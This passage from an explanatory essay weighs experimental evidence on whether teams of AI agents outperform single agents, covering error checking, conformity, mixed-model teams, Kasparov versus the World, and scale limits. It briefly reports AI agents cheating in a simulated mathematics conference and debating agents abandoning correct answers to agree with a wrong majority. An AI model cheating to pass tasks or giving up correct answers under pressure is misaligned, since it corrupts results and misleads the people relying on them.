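To separate the two effects, Tan and colleagues restarted all three setups in the same way, using runs that had stopped improving on that problem. The single agent then gained 4.5%, the separate agents 7.0% and the team 9.2%. With only three repetitions and a wide spread, the difference between 7.0% and 9.2% could easily be chance. The separate agents also began from a higher score and still finished slightly ahead of the team, at about 1.05 million points versus 1.04 million. Restarting clearly helped, and so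 did having four agents instead of one, but it is less clear whether communication added anything. Before the first restart, the team was 13% ahead of the separate agents on one task and slightly behind on another.

Communication seems to help most when different agents have different pieces of a solution, as in the physics search. It helps less when any agent could find the whole solution alone, because running several agents separately already gives more chances of finding it.

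### Errors, checking and conformity

A second agent can catch mistakes that the first one missed. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, teams whose agents checked each other's work made about 23% fewer factual errors than single agents, and 31% fewer in financial analysis. Single agents lost information they had established earlier in 16–25% of cases, compared with 8% for teams in which a coordinator combined the results.

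Kim and colleagues found that teams of agents that didn't communicate made slightly more errors than single agents. They also report that these teams amplified errors 17-fold, compared with 4-fold for teams with a coordinator, but those figures measure the extra work that errors caused in the agents' transcripts. Teams' failure rate on tasks was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of single agents. These teams never voted on their answers, which would have been the simplest way to use several opinions to cancel out mistakes.

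Checking works only if the agents are willing to disagree. Tan and colleagues cite studies in which debating agents gave up correct answers to agree with a wrong majority, and in which discussion drifted towards a compromise that held back the best member. Such a group fails the test for collective intelligence even if one member knew the answer from the start. Agents' proposals also become more alike when they read each other's complete solutions, which reduces the variety that made the group useful.

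Communication can spread bad practice through a larger group, but it can also help agents resist it. In the simulated mathematics conference that Genewein and colleagues describe, the agents that objected to the cheating could organise a boycott only because they could communicate too. If a single agent working alone had found the trick, no other agent could have objected. Still, a project would be unwise to count on agents objecting before the cheating had ruined its results.

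### Copies or different models

Singer and Garzino Demo argued that groups benefit from members that think differently. If so, teams that combine different models should beat teams of copies of one model. Kim and colleagues tested 13 such combinations on the web search task. With a coordinator, mixed teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams made up only of the stronger model. Mixed teams that debated scored 2 points higher, and most of that gain seemed to come from the stronger member.

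In tests, mixing stronger and weaker models from the same company helped debating teams of Anthropic's models but made almost no difference with Google's. The mixed Anthropic teams got 47% right, compared with 37% for teams of only its strong models. A weak coordinator with strong workers generally did better than a strong coordinator with weak workers.

These results don't refute the argument for diversity, which is about models that are roughly equally good but have different blind spots. Many of these teams combined a good model with a worse one, which made them more diverse but also lowered their average ability. A better experiment would use equally strong models from different developers on problems where they are known to make different mistakes.

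The experiments so far show that copies of a model can achieve more as a group than they do working separately. All the agents in the physics search were copies of Claude, but they found different parts of the solution because they had explored different possibilities. Genewein and colleagues leave open the question of how far such groups can go without more fundamental differences between their members.

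### Kasparov versus the World

Evidence from humans is also mixed on whether having more people can make up for lower individual ability. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky used a chess game to argue that many brains are a poor substitute for one better brain. In 1999, Garry Kasparov, then world champion, beat a team of more than 50,000 people who discussed the game online and voted on each move.

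Yudkowsky later added a correction saying that Kasparov had been reading his opponents' discussion forum during the game, so he knew their thinking but they couldn't know his. Yudkowsky accepted that this made the game substantially weaker evidence.

The game also doesn't answer the question in the formula, because Kasparov wasn't a member of the World team. The team may well have played better than any of its members would have alone, which would make it collectively intelligent even though it lost. To get superintelligence from a group of human-level systems, a project needs the group to be far better than its best member.

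Yudkowsky's other example was science, which has sped up far less than the number of scientists has grown. The 18-fold increase in the number of researchers needed to keep up Moore's law fits this pattern. This may be because large groups of scientists waste effort on duplicated work and communication, or because the remaining discoveries are harder to make. AI agents might avoid much of the waste, but they would face the same hard problems.

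AI copies could work together better than 50,000 chess players. The copies can all have the same goal, so they don't compete for credit or promotions. Genewein and colleagues also expect them to exchange information much faster than people can.

AI agents' biggest advantage may be that they can split into two, as Evans and colleagues describe. Someone who explains a task to another person always leaves something out, but a new copy of an agent can start with everything the original knew. Tan and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents that split this way, together with their files, did better than a single line of work at the same cost. The copies still have to combine their results, which they now do mostly by writing text. Kim and colleagues suggest that future models might share their internal calculations directly, which could make teams cheaper and faster than the ones in these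 experiments.

### Small teams with one owner

Apart from the Moltbook test, these experiments used small groups. Kim and colleagues tested teams of up to nine agents and gave them an average of 4,800 tokens per attempt, about the length of a long magazine article. Their strongest models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025. The physics search used up to 48 agents. Judging whether millions of copies could outperform tens of thousands of experts would require extrapolating from these groups by a factor of 20,000 or more, and nobody has shown that the same patterns hold at that scale.

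Longer projects are also harder to evaluate. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* describes how the company behind the coding tool Cursor had a large group of agents build a web browser from scratch. The group worked for a long time and produced a browser that worked as a proof of concept but "fell far short of polished software". A browser has no single score that would show whether the group did better than one agent could have with the same budget.

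All the successful groups also had one organiser that chose the task, supplied the computing power and decided how the agents could communicate. Their results are therefore evidence about what a project could do with many copies of its own AI. In an open ecosystem, agents have different owners, who may keep information secret, charge for help or refuse to cooperate. Moltbook comes closest to this, but its agents had no reason to help each other. A better test would have agents from many companies work together for months on problems that someone would pay to solve, and compare their results with those of one company's agents on the same budget.
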